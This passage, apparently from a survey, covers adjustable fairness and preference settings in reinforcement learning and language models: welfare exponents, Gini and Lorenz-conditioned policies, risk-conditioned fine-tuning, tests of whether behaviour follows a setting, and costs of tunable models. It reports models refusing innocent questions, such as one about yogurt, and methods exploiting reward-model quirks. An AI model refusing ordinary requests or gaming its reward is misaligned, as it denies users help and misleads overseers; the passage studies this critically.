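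*k* determines how far the system moves towards one welfare function, and the deployer can change it at any time. It is not an inequality exponent, and using a different welfare function requires training a new QFair. The rescaling also makes *k* harder to interpret. With two actions, the rescaled predictions are always −1 and +1 unless they tie, so a trivial difference in welfare influences the system as much as a large one.

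The paper says it aims to optimize the welfare of expected rewards, but the increases in its proof add up to expected welfare. A deployer who adopts the method should assume that it optimizes for expected welfare.

The experiments used rewards for resources and animal populations, not for people. In a simulation of sea otters and the abalone they eat, the adjusted policies balanced the two populations better than the original policies or policies trained directly on Gini welfare. The smaller of the two populations was also larger under the adjusted policies than under the others. Results were much weaker on two other tasks, harvesting four crops that regrow at different speeds and collecting three kinds of object in a maze. The table gives averages for policies trained with PPO.

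| Policy | Crops, total | Crops, worst-served | Maze, total | Maze, worst-served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 700 | 0.01 | 290 | 0.03 |
| Adjusted at run time | 804 | 0.03 | 296 | 0.22 |
| Trained on Gini welfare | 483 | 52.12 | 280 | 57.05 |

The adjustment raised the total on both tasks, which a deployer with *p* = 1 would welcome. It did almost nothing for the worst-served crop or object, so a deployer with a very low *p* would much prefer the policy trained on Gini welfare. The adjustment probably helped so little there because the original policy hardly ever collected the neglected crop. Reweighting can only shift probability among actions the policy already takes, and QFair can learn little about a crop's value from recorded runs that rarely include it. Training for fairness does not reliably help the worst-served crop either, since the policies trained on Gini welfare with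 two other learning algorithms also left it with almost nothing.

The method also requires the system to observe every group's reward as it acts, so that it can keep the list *R* up to date. This is easy in a game, but in a benefits or health programme the effect on a person's welfare may become visible only months later.

### Training a policy with fairness as an input

Developers can make the fairness setting an input by varying it during training, as they do with preference weights. The closest published example is *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2026), which extends envelope Q-learning so that one network covers many sets of Gini weights. During training, the algorithm draws a set of weights, sorts them in descending order and gives them to the network, which learns to maximise Gini welfare under them. One version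 also receives the rewards collected so far, and another learns to randomise its actions where that is fairer. In three test domains, these methods found fairer policies than standard multi-objective baselines.

With two groups, the Gini setting is a single number, the weight $\omega_1$ on the worse-off group. Like *p*, it ranges from the average (at 0.5) to the minimum (at 1). On the curved frontier, the outcome is (8.94, 2.24) at $\omega_1$ = 0.5, (7.07, 3.54) at 2/3 (the same as for *p* = 0), and (4.47, 4.47) at 0.8. Raising $\omega_1$ further changes nothing because the groups are already equal. With more groups, the setting is a list of numbers, one fewer than the number of groups. A deployer can then make finer distinctions than *p* allows but has more numbers to justify.

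Siddique and colleagues also prove that any policy that maximizes Gini welfare also maximizes some ordinary weighted sum. This supports searching a preference-conditioned policy for a fair outcome, but the result depends on the frontier not curving inward. If the only options were (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), a strongly egalitarian Gini function would rank (4, 4) highest, but no weighted sum would.

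Lorenz-conditioned networks sound similar but put the fairness parameter in a different place. *Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance* (Michailidis, Röpke and colleagues, 2026) builds on a method for comparing income distributions. The method sorts the rewards from lowest to highest and takes running totals, so (8, 0) becomes (0, 8) and (5, 3) becomes (3, 8). One outcome Lorenz-dominates another if its running totals are at least as high at every position and higher in at least one. So (5, 3) dominates (8, 0) because it shares the same total more equally. The Lorenz front is the set of outcomes that no other outcome Lorenz-dominates.

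A parameter λ relaxes the test by comparing outcomes on λ times the sorted rewards plus 1 − λ times the running totals. At λ = 0 this is the full Lorenz test, and at λ = 1 it is ordinary dominance between sorted lists, which rules out fewer outcomes. On the curved frontier, the outcomes that remain at λ = 0 run from (4.47, 4.47) to (8.94, 2.24), exactly those selected by exponents from minus infinity to 1. The range extends to (9.70, 1.21) at λ = 0.5 and to (10, 0) at λ = 1. So λ sets how unequal an outcome can be before the algorithm discards it, but someone still has to choose among the outcomes that remain.

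λ is set before training, and changing it requires a new network. The network receives the current situation, the number of steps remaining and a desired reward for each group, so a deployer can still request different rewards after training. The algorithm uses λ to choose which past runs to keep and trains the network to imitate them. To find better runs, it gives the network targets slightly higher than the rewards from a good stored run.

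Michailidis and colleagues tested this on the design of a new transport line in Xi'an and in Amsterdam. They divided each city into cells and grouped the cells by average house price. Each group's reward was the share of its travel demand that the line would meet, so the rewards represent groups of residents, which is rare in this literature. They varied the number of groups from two to ten and compared their method with an earlier one that keeps every policy on the Pareto front. In Xi'an, the Lorenz version had a higher equality-adjusted score for every number of groups. This score is the total reward multiplied by one minus the Gini coefficient of inequality. The earlier method's hypervolume fell sharply beyond seven groups. With ten groups, it returned more than 60 policies, which is more than a deployer could realistically compare, while the Lorenz version returned fewer than ten. As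 λ rose from 0 to 1, hypervolume increased and the equality-adjusted score fell, as intended.

Even the strictest setting can keep a policy that leaves somebody with nothing. Michailidis and colleagues give the example of (8, 0) and (3, 4), whose running totals, counted from the worst-off person up, are (0, 8) and (3, 7). Neither dominates the other, because the second gives the worst-off person more but the first has the higher overall total. They therefore added versions of the method that steer training towards a more balanced target.

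### Aversion to risk and aversion to inequality

*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* trains one language model with an adjustable aversion to risk rather than inequality. The model takes a risk level α between 0 and 1, and its objective for each prompt is the average reward of the worst α share of the answers it might give. If one of ten equally likely answers scores 1, another scores 3 and the other eight score 9, the objective is 7.6 at α = 1, 2 at α = 0.2 and 1 at α = 0.1. A lower α gives rare bad answers more weight.

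Training uses an equivalent formula,

$$\max_{\eta}\left(\eta - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\ \eta - Z)\big]\right),$$

where *Z* is the reward of a random answer, including a penalty for leaving the starting model. In the example, α = 0.2 and η = 3 give 3 − 5 × 0.2 = 2. A small network learns to predict the threshold η for each prompt and risk level. Another turns α into a mixture of five sets of added parameters, because the right mixture doesn't change in proportion to α.

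The main experiments used a model with 70 million parameters, trained at risk levels (α) of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and tested at the levels in between. On a task about avoiding harmful answers, it scored 8.54 at α = 0.2 and 9.19 at α = 0.8. Specialist models trained for those levels scored 8.58 and 9.21. An untrained model with the risk level described in its prompt scored 0.98 and 1.63. The five sets added about 1 per cent to the number of parameters, and training took 8 per cent longer than for one specialist.

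The model clearly learned to handle several levels at once, but the results show less benefit from adjusting the level. A single specialist trained at α = 0.1 scored 8.48 and 9.14 on the same two tests, so a deployer could have always used this model, the most cautious one, with almost no loss in score. The difference was larger for writing positive film reviews, where at α = 0.8 that specialist scored 0.79 and the adjustable model scored 0.90, though the standard deviations were 0.2 or more.

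Risk aversion of this kind compares answers to the same prompt, while inequality aversion compares people. If a model always gives group 1 answers worth 8 and group 2 answers worth 2, the inequality is large, but making answers more predictable won't reduce it because each group's answers already have a constant value. If instead everyone has an even chance of getting 8 or 2 on each question, the risk is considerable, but the groups do equally well over many questions. A deployer who lowers α to protect a badly served group may therefore only make that group's answers more consistent.

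The same formula does measure inequality if the worst share is taken over people instead of answers. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) describes a method by Fan, Qi and Xu that chooses a policy to maximise the average welfare of the worst-off α share of the population. At α = 1 this is the utilitarian average, and as α falls it gets closer to counting only the worst-off. *Leave No One Undermined* (2025) applies a related idea to rules that assign treatments. It raises each person's regret, meaning the shortfall from the best treatment for that person, to a power, averages the result over the population, and, following Atkinson, interprets the power as aversion to inequality. But people with equal regret can have very different welfare. If a rich person and a poor person each lose 1, a rule that compares only regret counts them as perfectly equal.

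No published language model appears to take *p* itself as an input. *When to Ask a Question* comes close in theory by deriving how an AI tool's best answers and its best policy for asking clarifying questions change with an inequality parameter equal to 1 − *p*. However, it calculates the best policy for a given value and does not train a model that takes the value as an input.

Developers could build such a model from existing methods. They could draw a random *p* for each training batch, condition the model on it as the risk-conditioned model is conditioned on α, and weight each group's reward by that group's current average raised to the power *p* − 1. They would have to estimate those averages separately for different exponents, because a group that does badly at *p* = 1 may do well at *p* = −1. The exponent has no lower bound, but Kim and colleagues' starting value gives a sensible limit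 for training. With 12 groups and a tolerance of 10 per cent, training would not need to go below about −24. It would be harder to find a reward for each group that measures its members' welfare on a scale comparable across groups, because the usual rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness do not do this.

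## Testing whether behaviour follows the setting

A policy that accepts a setting may still ignore it or respond in the wrong direction. Researchers have only recently tested for these faults directly, using preference weights on game scores, robot movements and qualities of answers. The results show how a developer could test a welfare setting, but not how well such a setting works for groups of people.

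### Why the usual scores miss an ignored setting

On the curved frontier from the previous section, the best outcomes for preference weights of 0.5, 1/3 and 0.2 on group 1 are (8.94, 2.24), (7.07, 3.54) and (4.47, 4.47). Three hypothetical policies are tested at those settings. The first delivers exactly these outcomes. The second delivers them in reverse order, so group 1 gets less as its preference weight rises. The third gives both groups 4.47 at every setting.

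| Policy | Hypervolume | Expected utility, best in set | Expected utility, as delivered | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the setting | 33.4 | 4.93 | 4.93 | 0.84 |
| Reverses the setting | 33.4 | 4.93 | 4.25 | 0.76 |
| Ignores the setting | 20.0 | 4.47 | 4.47 | 0.94 |

Hypervolume, measured here from (0, 0), depends only on which outcomes a policy produces, so the obedient and reversed policies get the same score. The constant policy scores lower, but only because all three are on the frontier. If the obedient policy lost a quarter of its reward because it had to serve many settings, its hypervolume would be 18.8, below the constant policy's 20.

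Expected utility usually means

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{w}}\Big[\max_{\mathbf{v}\in F}\ \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{v}\Big],$$

where *F* is the set of outcomes the policy produced at any setting. For each **w**, the formula takes the best outcome in the set, even if the policy delivered it at a different setting. *One Policy, Many Styles* uses the same name for a stricter version, which scores the outcome that the policy actually delivered at **w**. This version exposes the reversed policy, but the constant policy still gets 91 per cent of the obedient policy's score.

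Cosine similarity measures the angle between the list of preference weights and the list of rewards. It ranks the constant policy first in this example because equal rewards point in roughly the same direction as many lists of preference weights. It also doesn't show the direction of an error, since the outcomes (8, 4) and (4, 8) both score 0.95 when the preference weights are equal.

Scores for the worst setting have a similar weakness. *Which Preferences to Train On?* reports the lowest weighted sum at any setting and the gap between the highest and lowest sums. In the example, the lowest sum is 4.47 for both the obedient and the constant policy. The gap is 1.12 for the obedient policy and zero for the constant one, which makes the constant policy look better. The paper warns that a small gap can mean a policy ignores its setting.

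### Rank correlations in three games

In May 2026, de las Heras Molins and colleagues showed that trained policies have the same problem, using three games whose rewards they split into separate parts. In Tetris, a policy earns rewards for dropping pieces quickly, rotating them and clearing several lines at once. In Snake, it earns rewards for eating food and the remains of other snakes, and is penalised for collisions. In a battle arena game, teams of five earn rewards for gaining experience and destroying towers, and are penalised for dying.

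The experiment compared a multi-objective PPO policy that takes preference weights as input with two baselines that don't: ordinary PPO trained on a single total reward, and multi-objective PPO without the preference input. For each method and game, the researchers trained 30 agents, kept the one with the best performance and reward, and ran it 30 times. The preference-conditioned agent got a different list of weights on each run, with the lists evenly spaced over the possible range.

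| Game and policy | Hypervolume | Expected utility | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetris, ordinary PPO | 0.127 | 5.680 | 0.651 |
| Tetris, no preference input | 0.118 | 5.706 | 0.646 |
| Tetris, preference-conditioned | 0.428 | 5.817 | 0.716 |
| Snake, ordinary PPO | 1.168 | 1.990 | 0.783 |
| Snake, no preference input | 0.310 | 1.762 | 0.760 |
| Snake, preference-conditioned | 1.021 | 1.971 | 0.783 |
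| Arena, ordinary PPO | 1.330 | 2.307 | 0.788 |
| Arena, no preference input | 0.345 | 1.648 | 0.764 |
| Arena, preference-conditioned | 0.365 | 1.690 | 0.848 |

The preference-conditioned policy ranked first on all three measures only in Tetris. In the arena game, ordinary PPO had more than three times the hypervolume of the preference-conditioned policy, even though nobody could steer the PPO policy.

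de las Heras Molins and colleagues then ranked the 30 settings by the preference weight on one reward, ranked them again by how much of that reward the policy earned, and correlated the two rankings. This is Spearman's rank correlation. It is 1 if the orders match, −1 if they are opposite and about 0 if they are unrelated. Kendall's tau also compares orders, but Spearman's measure gives more importance to settings that are many places out of order.

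| Game | Rank correlation for each reward |
|---|---|
| Tetris | clearing several lines 0.874, dropping quickly 0.733, rotating 0.695 |
| Snake | avoiding collisions 0.959, eating food −0.160, eating remains −0.655 |
| Arena | gaining experience 0.737, avoiding death 0.520, destroying towers 0.056 |

All three settings worked in Tetris. In Snake, the policy earned less from eating remains as the preference weight on that reward rose. De las Heras Molins and colleagues think the design of the rewards may explain this. The reward for remains is a tenth of the reward for food and a hundredth of the collision penalty. Preference weights add up to 1, so raising the weight on remains also lowers the weight on avoiding collisions, and the snakes may have died before they could eat much.

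Snake also shows why each reward needs its own correlation. One preference weight worked almost perfectly and another worked backwards, yet the three correlations average 0.05, which alone would suggest that the policy ignores its setting.

These results come from one selected agent per game, so they don't show how often training produces a controllable policy. A developer who selects agents by game performance, as this study did, could discard the more controllable ones.

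### Response, leakage and selectivity

A reward that rises by only 0.001 at each step has a perfect rank correlation. In October 2026, *One Policy, Many Styles* added measures of how much behaviour changes and what else changes with it. The five style rewards for its simulated humanoids were for saving energy, swinging the arms, lifting the feet, keeping the feet apart and moving smoothly. For each style, the test raised the preference weight from 0.05 to 0.95 over 15 evenly spaced values, keeping the other four in proportion to one another. It produced four measures:

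- **Response** is the average rise in a style's own reward per unit of preference weight. The paper calls it Self-PRR, short for preference–reward responsiveness.
- **Leakage**, or Cross-PRR, is the average size of the change in the other rewards per unit of preference weight, whether they rise or fall.
- **Selectivity** is the average response across styles divided by the average leakage.
- **Rank accuracy** is the share of pairs of settings in which the higher preference weight earned more of its reward.

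For example, if the reward for arm swing rises from 0.20 to 0.65 during the test, the response is 0.45/0.9 = 0.5. If the other four rewards change by 0.09, −0.09, −0.18 and 0, the leakage is 0.1.

The table gives the results for the study's two simulators, ProtoMotions and MimicKit, by the stage at which training combined the rewards.

| Simulator and what training combined | Response | Leakage | Selectivity | Rank accuracy |
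|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoMotions, raw rewards | 0.454 | 0.285 | 1.61 | 0.847 |
| ProtoMotions, advantages | 0.232 | 0.108 | 2.16 | 0.811 |
| ProtoMotions, clipped terms | 0.225 | 0.112 | 2.04 | 0.792 |
| MimicKit, raw rewards | 0.510 | 0.402 | 1.27 | 0.924 |
| MimicKit, advantages | 0.485 | 0.350 | 1.39 | 0.937 |
| MimicKit, clipped terms | 0.500 | 0.352 | 1.42 | 0.937 |

In ProtoMotions, combining the rewards later also lowered the reward for walking in the right direction at the right speed, from 0.76 to about 0.41. The setting did not include that reward, so a developer who tested only the five styles would have missed the drop.

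The averages also don't show that one style, smoothness, hardly responded to its preference weight. The ProtoMotions policy with the highest selectivity had a rank accuracy of 0.98 for lifting the feet but only 0.53 for smoothness, about what random fluctuation would produce. Its response for smoothness was 0.009 and its leakage was 0.037, so raising the weight on smoothness changed the other rewards about four times as much as smoothness itself.

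A smaller test in a driving simulator with nine rewards had worse results. When training combined raw rewards or clipped terms, leakage was more than seven times the response. When it combined advantages, the two were nearly equal, with a response of 0.026 and leakage of 0.025. The study calls this test preliminary, and the spread it reports comes from repeating the evaluation, not the training.

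The response measure averages the slopes between neighbouring values. Because the 15 values are evenly spaced, this average equals the difference between the two end results divided by 0.9, and the 13 results in between cancel out. A reward that rises steadily therefore gets the same response as one that rises by the same amount in the first step and then stays flat. Leakage has the same problem, so another reward could fall sharply halfway through the test and recover without affecting the leakage score. Rank accuracy, however, uses all 15 results.

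Selectivity is uninformative with only two groups. Raising group 1's preference weight lowers group 2's by the same amount, so every change counts once as response and once as leakage, and selectivity is 1 whenever both rewards respond in the right direction. With more groups, some leakage is still unavoidable. For example, if health workers can make only a fixed number of calls, more calls to one group mean fewer to others. Leakage is therefore a fault only when it exceeds what the frontier requires.

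### Is a rising response the right standard?

These tests assume that a reward should rise with its own preference weight. de las Heras Molins and colleagues describe this as a natural assumption that researchers often leave unstated. For weighted sums, a slightly weaker version of it is provable. Suppose the developer raises the preference weight on reward *i* and keeps the others in proportion, so that the new weights are $\mathbf{w}' = (1-t)\mathbf{w} + t\,\mathbf{e}_i$, where $\mathbf{e}_i$ puts everything on reward *i*. Let **v** be the best outcome at **w** and **v**′ the best at **w**′. Since **v**′ is at least as good as **v** at **w**′,

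$$(1-t)\,\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{v}' + t\,v'_i \ \ge\ (1-t)\,\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{v} + t\,v_i.$$

Since **v** is at least as good as **v**′ at **w**, the inequality can hold only if $v'_i \ge v_i$. A policy that makes the best choice at every setting therefore never earns less of reward *i* in this kind of test. The humanoid study varied its preference weights in this way, so a drop in reward *i* larger than the noise would show that training had gone wrong.

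The proof fails if the other preference weights change relative to one another. Suppose a policy can deliver rewards of (5, 5, 0) or (0, 0, 10). The first outcome is better at preference weights of (0.3, 0.7, 0), and the second is better at (0.4, 0, 0.6). A policy that chooses correctly both times therefore lowers the first reward from 5 to 0 even though its preference weight rises. The 30 settings in the games included such changes, so even a perfect policy might have a rank correlation below 1. The −0.655 in Snake is harder to explain this way, because evenly spread settings also include many comparisons in which the reward should hold steady or rise. But the proof doesn't cover competing players, and in Snake many snakes share one board.

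The rule that a reward must always rise is too strict when the best outcome stays the same over a range of settings. In the earlier choice between (10, 1) and (4, 4), a perfect policy switches outcomes once, when group 1's preference weight passes 1/3. Of the 15 values in the humanoid test, five are below 1/3 and ten are above. Rank accuracy counts ties as failures, so the perfect policy gets credit for only 50 of the 105 pairs, a score of 0.48. Its Spearman correlation would be 0.82.

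Rank tests also miss some failures. A policy that delivered only half of every achievable reward would pass them all, and they do not measure whether the size of the response matches the request. Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, test for such a match, though in a model that scores answers rather than in a policy. The setting in their model is a list of example comparisons. They reversed a share of the examples and checked how often the model followed the reversed preference on new pairs. If they reversed 30 per cent, the model should follow the reversed preference 30 per cent of the time. The average error over 11 shares fell from 0.099 with eight examples to 0.076 with 64.

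A model that followed the reversed preference 40 per cent of the time with no examples reversed, rising steadily to 60 per cent with all of them reversed, would have a perfect rank correlation but an average error of 0.22. Hong and colleagues can measure this error because their setting and the model's response are both shares. A preference weight can't be compared directly with the response in this way. At a preference weight of 0.6, the fisherman described earlier does best under a weighted sum by gathering only wood, so a 60 per cent response would be a mistake.

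### Cross-scoring an exponent

A developer can test whether behaviour follows the exponent by running the policy at several exponents and scoring every outcome with each exponent's welfare function. The outcome produced at a given exponent should score at least as high under that exponent's welfare function as the outcomes produced at the others. The three outcomes on the curved frontier pass this test. Checking whether one reward rises with the exponent wouldn't work, because the exponent isn't tied to any one group's reward.

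| Setting | Outcome | Average | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 1 | (8.94, 2.24) | 5.59 | 4.47 | 2.24 |
| *p* = 0 | (7.07, 3.54) | 5.30 | 5.00 | 3.54 |
| *p* = −∞ | (4.47, 4.47) | 4.47 | 4.47 | 4.47 |

If another exponent scored higher than *p* = 0 in the geometric-mean column, a deployer who wanted the highest geometric mean would do better to enter that exponent, so the *p* = 0 setting would have failed. A policy that reversed the settings would fail at *p* = 1 and at minus infinity, and one that ignored them would produce ties in every column. Two exponents may tie simply because the same outcome is best under both, but ties everywhere mean that the setting has no effect. The developer also has to score outcomes by the quantity the policy was meant to optimise, which is either the welfare of expected rewards or expected welfare.

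Passing the test doesn't show that the policy is good. Suppose the *p* = 0 setting delivers (8.5, 2.6) instead of (7.07, 3.54). Its geometric mean is 4.70, still above 4.47, and the other two settings have the highest scores in their own columns, so the policy passes. But the geometric mean is 6 per cent below the best possible, and group 2 gets about a quarter less than it should.

Testing more exponents would catch this error. The best outcome for *p* = 0.5 is (7.83, 3.11), whose geometric mean of 4.93 is higher than 4.70. However, the best outcomes for neighbouring exponents have similar scores, so a finer test needs more precise measurements. The correct outcomes for *p* = 0 and *p* = 0.5 have geometric means only 1.3 per cent apart. If individual rewards have a standard deviation of half their mean, separating the two geometric means by two standard errors takes roughly 6,000 independent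 observations per group at each setting.

Even a very fine test would miss a loss that affects all settings equally. If a policy delivered half of every reward, all its power means would halve, and every setting would still score highest in its own column. Developers also need to compare the policy with specialists trained for some of the exponents. A specialist's score isn't an upper limit, because its training can fall short too. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, for instance, a single model that takes preference weights as input matched or beat models trained separately for each setting.

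No published study appears to have run this cross-scoring test on a policy that takes an exponent. Kim and colleagues come closest, comparing the stored policies in their portfolio with the best available policy at each exponent.

### Plateaus and untrained settings

A policy can pass a test over the whole range of settings and still fail to respond in part of it. In the ProtoMotions test, the reward for saving energy levelled off by a preference weight of about 0.4 under every method, so more than half of the range had little effect. De las Heras Molins and colleagues also found rewards that stopped rising past a certain preference weight, and LambdaMix gave identical scores at five of 11 settings on one task. A plateau is correct if the best outcome doesn't change across it. The developer can check this by training a specialist for a setting at the far end of the plateau. If the specialist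 earns a higher weighted sum there, the policy has stopped responding too early.

Deployers may also choose settings that training never used. He et al. tested their language-model method, Multi-Objective Control, on four sets of random preference weights for two answer qualities. Kendall's tau was 1.00 (perfect ordering) in every set, compared with 0.6 to 1.0 for Rewards-in-Context. But training had covered the range in steps of 0.1, so no new setting was more than 0.05 from a trained one. Each set also appears to have contained only five settings, so a random ordering would have a 1 in 120 chance of being correct.

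The calculation of tau for two qualities was also lenient. It ordered the outcomes by their angle from a reference point at (−2, −2). This angle depends on the balance between the two rewards, not on either one alone. Suppose the outcome moves from (1, 1) to (0.8, 0) as the preference weight on the first reward rises. The first reward falls, but the second falls further, so the angle changes in the right direction and the pair counts as correct. The lower average with three qualities, mentioned earlier, came from calculating tau for each reward separately, which is stricter and gave 0.83 for harmlessness, 0.65 for humour and 0.51 for helpfulness.

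*Which Objectives Need a Dial?* makes a more demanding comparison, between specialists and settings without their own trained model. The study trained models at six preference weights on helpfulness against harmlessness, then approximated five settings either by using the nearest trained model or by averaging the parameters of the two neighbours. Across the ten comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness scores, the nearest model differed detectably from the specialist in eight and the averaged model in five. Failing to detect a difference doesn't show that two models are equivalent. The study also trained each model only once, so some of the gaps may be due to chance differences between training runs.

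A model can learn some settings poorly even if its training formally includes them. *Which Preferences to Train On?* found that drawing preference weights close to equal worked well for trading off harmlessness against helpfulness. For humour against helpfulness, this left the model with almost no range of behaviour, while drawing weights near the extremes worked. Preference coverage collapse, described earlier for simulated tasks, is a related failure.

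The paper's own method, MAESTRO, keeps shifting training towards the settings where the current model does worst. In tests that traded helpfulness against harmlessness, its lowest weighted sum at any setting was 0.76, compared with 0.41 for the next-best method. A low weighted sum can mean either that training has neglected a setting or that less is achievable there. On the curved frontier, for example, even a perfect policy scores 4.47 at a preference weight of 0.2, compared with 5.59 at 0.5. Comparing the model with specialists would distinguish the two cases.

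### New prompts and new ways of generating text

There is less evidence about prompts that differ from those used in training. Luo and colleagues found that methods that train a separate model for each setting generally performed worse than methods that need no training, and they suspect the cause was a mismatch between training and test data. *Which Preferences to Train On?* reports that MAESTRO's lead was largest on a dataset with longer prompts. Its explanation is that a short statement of the preference weights has less influence on the answer when the prompt is longer, and that training against the rewards keeps the statement effective. Neither study isolated the cause of its result.

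MAESTRO transferred to new objectives to some extent. When a model trained on one pair of qualities was given prompts that named a different pair, it covered four to five times the range that the untrained model covered with the same prompts.

Changing how a model generates text can alter the apparent trade-off even if its parameters and preference weights stay the same. In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, models trained on answers rated by GPT-4 scored lower than the starting model on the second objective at every setting, which suggested a conflict between the objectives. These models also wrote answers of up to about 970 words, and more than 95 per cent of the answers repeated themselves. Blocking repetition shortened the answers by 59 per cent on average and raised both scores by 0.10 to 0.15. For models trained on human ratings, it shortened the answers by 49 per cent but barely changed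 the scores. A deployer who changes the generation method therefore needs to repeat the tests.

Averages over prompts can also hide opposite effects. Suppose a new setting raises a group's reward by 3 on half of the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other half. The average rises by 1, so this counts as a success in the rank tests. If the second half consists of medical questions, the members who ask them are worse off. Developers can check for this by running the tests separately on each kind of prompt.

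### Rewards that misstate people's welfare

All these tests use the reward to judge the outcome, so none can detect a mistake in the reward itself. *Which Preferences to Train On?* gives an example from a widely used dataset of conversations. With most of the preference weight on harmlessness, models refused innocent questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The harmlessness reward model used in training gave these refusals high scores, so the setting appeared to be working as intended. A different harmlessness model, not used in training, penalised the refusals.

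The researchers rescored every method's existing answers with reward models that were not used in training. MAESTRO stayed ahead, but Rewards-in-Context fell well behind the methods trained by reinforcement learning, which suggests that it had learned the quirks of its own reward models. Luo and colleagues likewise found that trained methods were more likely to exploit weaknesses in a reward model without giving useful answers. Rescoring takes little compute because it needs no new answers, but the second reward model can make the same mistakes as the first.

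These examples concern qualities of answers, and none of the studies compares a group's reward with what happened to its members. The same fault could affect a welfare exponent. Suppose the reward for a badly served group measures how polite the answers are, and the deployer lowers *p* to help that group. The answers become more polite, the group's reward rises, and the setting passes every rank test and cross-score. The developer would have to ask the group's members, or follow what happens to them, to discover that they still aren't getting useful answers.

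## Costs of a tunable model and limits on changing the setting

A runtime setting can save a developer many training runs, but the model may need more storage, run more slowly, perform worse or require extra testing. The figures below come from research experiments, most of which used two rewards for qualities of an answer. None come from commercial services or from settings that balance the welfare of different groups of people.

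### Training, storage and computation

The table compares the main approaches when there are *N* rewards.

| Approach | Training runs | What the deployer stores | What runs for each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | one per setting | one model or adapter per setting | one model |
| Preference weights in the prompt | one | one model | one model |
| LambdaMix | one | base model and *N* adapters | one model |
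| Rewarded soups | *N* | *N* specialists | one merged model |
| MOD | *N* | *N* specialists | *N* models |
| PARM | one, for a reward model | base model and reward model | both |
| Portfolio over exponents | one per optimisation | a few policies | one policy |

Running several models slows every answer. Lin and colleagues timed a version of MOD in which three small models, one per reward, guide a larger frozen one. It took 59 seconds to write 512 tokens, compared with 39 seconds for PARM, which had a third as many trainable parameters. A portfolio runs quickly, but building one can take a training run for each optimisation. Kim and colleagues needed between 7 and 144 optimisations.

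Training one model for all settings saves work because similar preference weights usually call for similar behaviour. De las Heras Molins and colleagues point out that separately trained policies must each learn the shared behaviour again.

Karouzos and Aletras counted the completions that LambdaMix and competing methods used to train Qwen3.5-9B with two rewards. A completion is one answer that the model writes during training.

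| Method | Training runs | Completions | Added parameters stored | Settings available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LambdaMix | 1 | 32,000 | 13.2 million | any |
| Preference weights in the prompt | 1 | 32,000 | 6.6 million | any |
| Merging two specialists | 2 | 64,000 | 13.2 million | any |
| Hierarchical experts (HoE) | 3 | 96,000 | 19.9 million | any |
| Five specialists | 5 | 160,000 | 33.1 million | 5 |

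Training LambdaMix takes as many completions as training one specialist, so it saves training only if a deployer wants more than one setting. The table doesn't include elapsed time, and nobody has tested whether 32,000 completions would be enough for more than two rewards.

The difference in storage is trivial, because five specialists add less than 0.4 per cent to the size of the base model and LambdaMix adds about 0.15 per cent. Storage becomes a serious problem only if the developer trains whole models instead of adapters, because five full copies would hold 45 billion parameters.

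### Performance at a given setting

In Karouzos and Aletras's experiments, LambdaMix usually did better than specialist models, although a model that has to serve every setting might do worse at each one than a specialist would. The table gives hypervolume, where higher is better, using the stronger of two sets of five specialists in each row.

| Task and model size | LambdaMix | Weights in the prompt | Merging | Specialists |
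|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness and harmlessness, 9 billion | 0.874 | 0.776 | 0.743 | 0.741 |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness, 27 billion | 0.855 | 0.796 | 0.748 | 0.752 |
| Mathematics with instructions, 9 billion | 0.810 | 0.522 | 0.685 | 0.695 |
| Mathematics with instructions, 27 billion | 0.890 | 0.572 | 0.796 | 0.830 |
| Rewriting comments, 9 billion | 0.386 | 0.332 | 0.419 | 0.426 |
| Rewriting comments, 27 billion | 0.446 | 0.353 | 0.360 | 0.441 |

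Hypervolume favours the tunable methods in this comparison because they contribute 11 outcomes and the specialists contribute five. But LambdaMix also scored higher at a single setting. With equal preference weights on the 9-billion-parameter model, it scored 5.59 for helpfulness and 8.49 for harmlessness, while the best specialist for that setting scored 5.04 and 7.75.

This is probably partly because the specialists had not learned all they could. With preference weights of (0.4, 0.6), LambdaMix scored 5.50 for helpfulness and 8.62 for harmlessness. No other method, including the specialists trained on helpfulness alone or harmlessness alone, scored above 5.44 for helpfulness or 8.49 for harmlessness at any setting. A fully trained specialist should score at least as well on its only reward as a model balancing two. Each specialist had one adapter, while LambdaMix had two, and each specialist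 trained for only 500 updates. LambdaMix made better use of limited training, but it might not beat specialists trained for much longer.

The prompted model did worse than the specialists on the mathematics task with all four base models, and the gap was wider at 27 billion parameters than at 9 billion. LambdaMix fell behind the specialists on the rewriting task with the smaller model. Karouzos and Aletras also averaged the weighted sum of rewards that each method achieved at the requested weights. On that task, LambdaMix averaged 0.675, about 2 per cent less than the specialists' 0.687. Training without normalising each reward separately raised LambdaMix to 0.690, closing the gap.

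Results from other methods are similarly close. The language model with an adjustable risk level scored within 0.04 of its specialists on avoiding harmful answers, and rewarded soups roughly matched models trained on mixtures of rewards. On six simulated robot tasks, Janmohamed and colleagues found that their method, which uses one preference-conditioned pair of networks, matched or beat an earlier method with a separate pair for each reward, though this did not test it against specialists for particular trade-offs. These experiments don't show a general penalty for being tunable, but some methods lose a lot on some tasks. A deployer who cares most about one setting should train a specialist for it and compare the two.

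### Serving users who want different settings

A server usually answers many users at once, because reading a model's parameters from memory takes much of the time and one reading can serve the whole batch. One reading can't serve users whose settings require different merged models. A merged model with 7 billion parameters takes about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so keeping models for 11 settings ready would take about 154 gigabytes. The server could instead group users by setting, but users with unusual settings would then wait longer.

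A deployer can avoid this with LambdaMix by leaving the adapters unmerged. For an input *x*, each layer then computes

$$W(\mathbf{w})\,x = W_0\,x + \frac{s}{r}\sum_i w_i\, B_i\,(A_i\, x).$$

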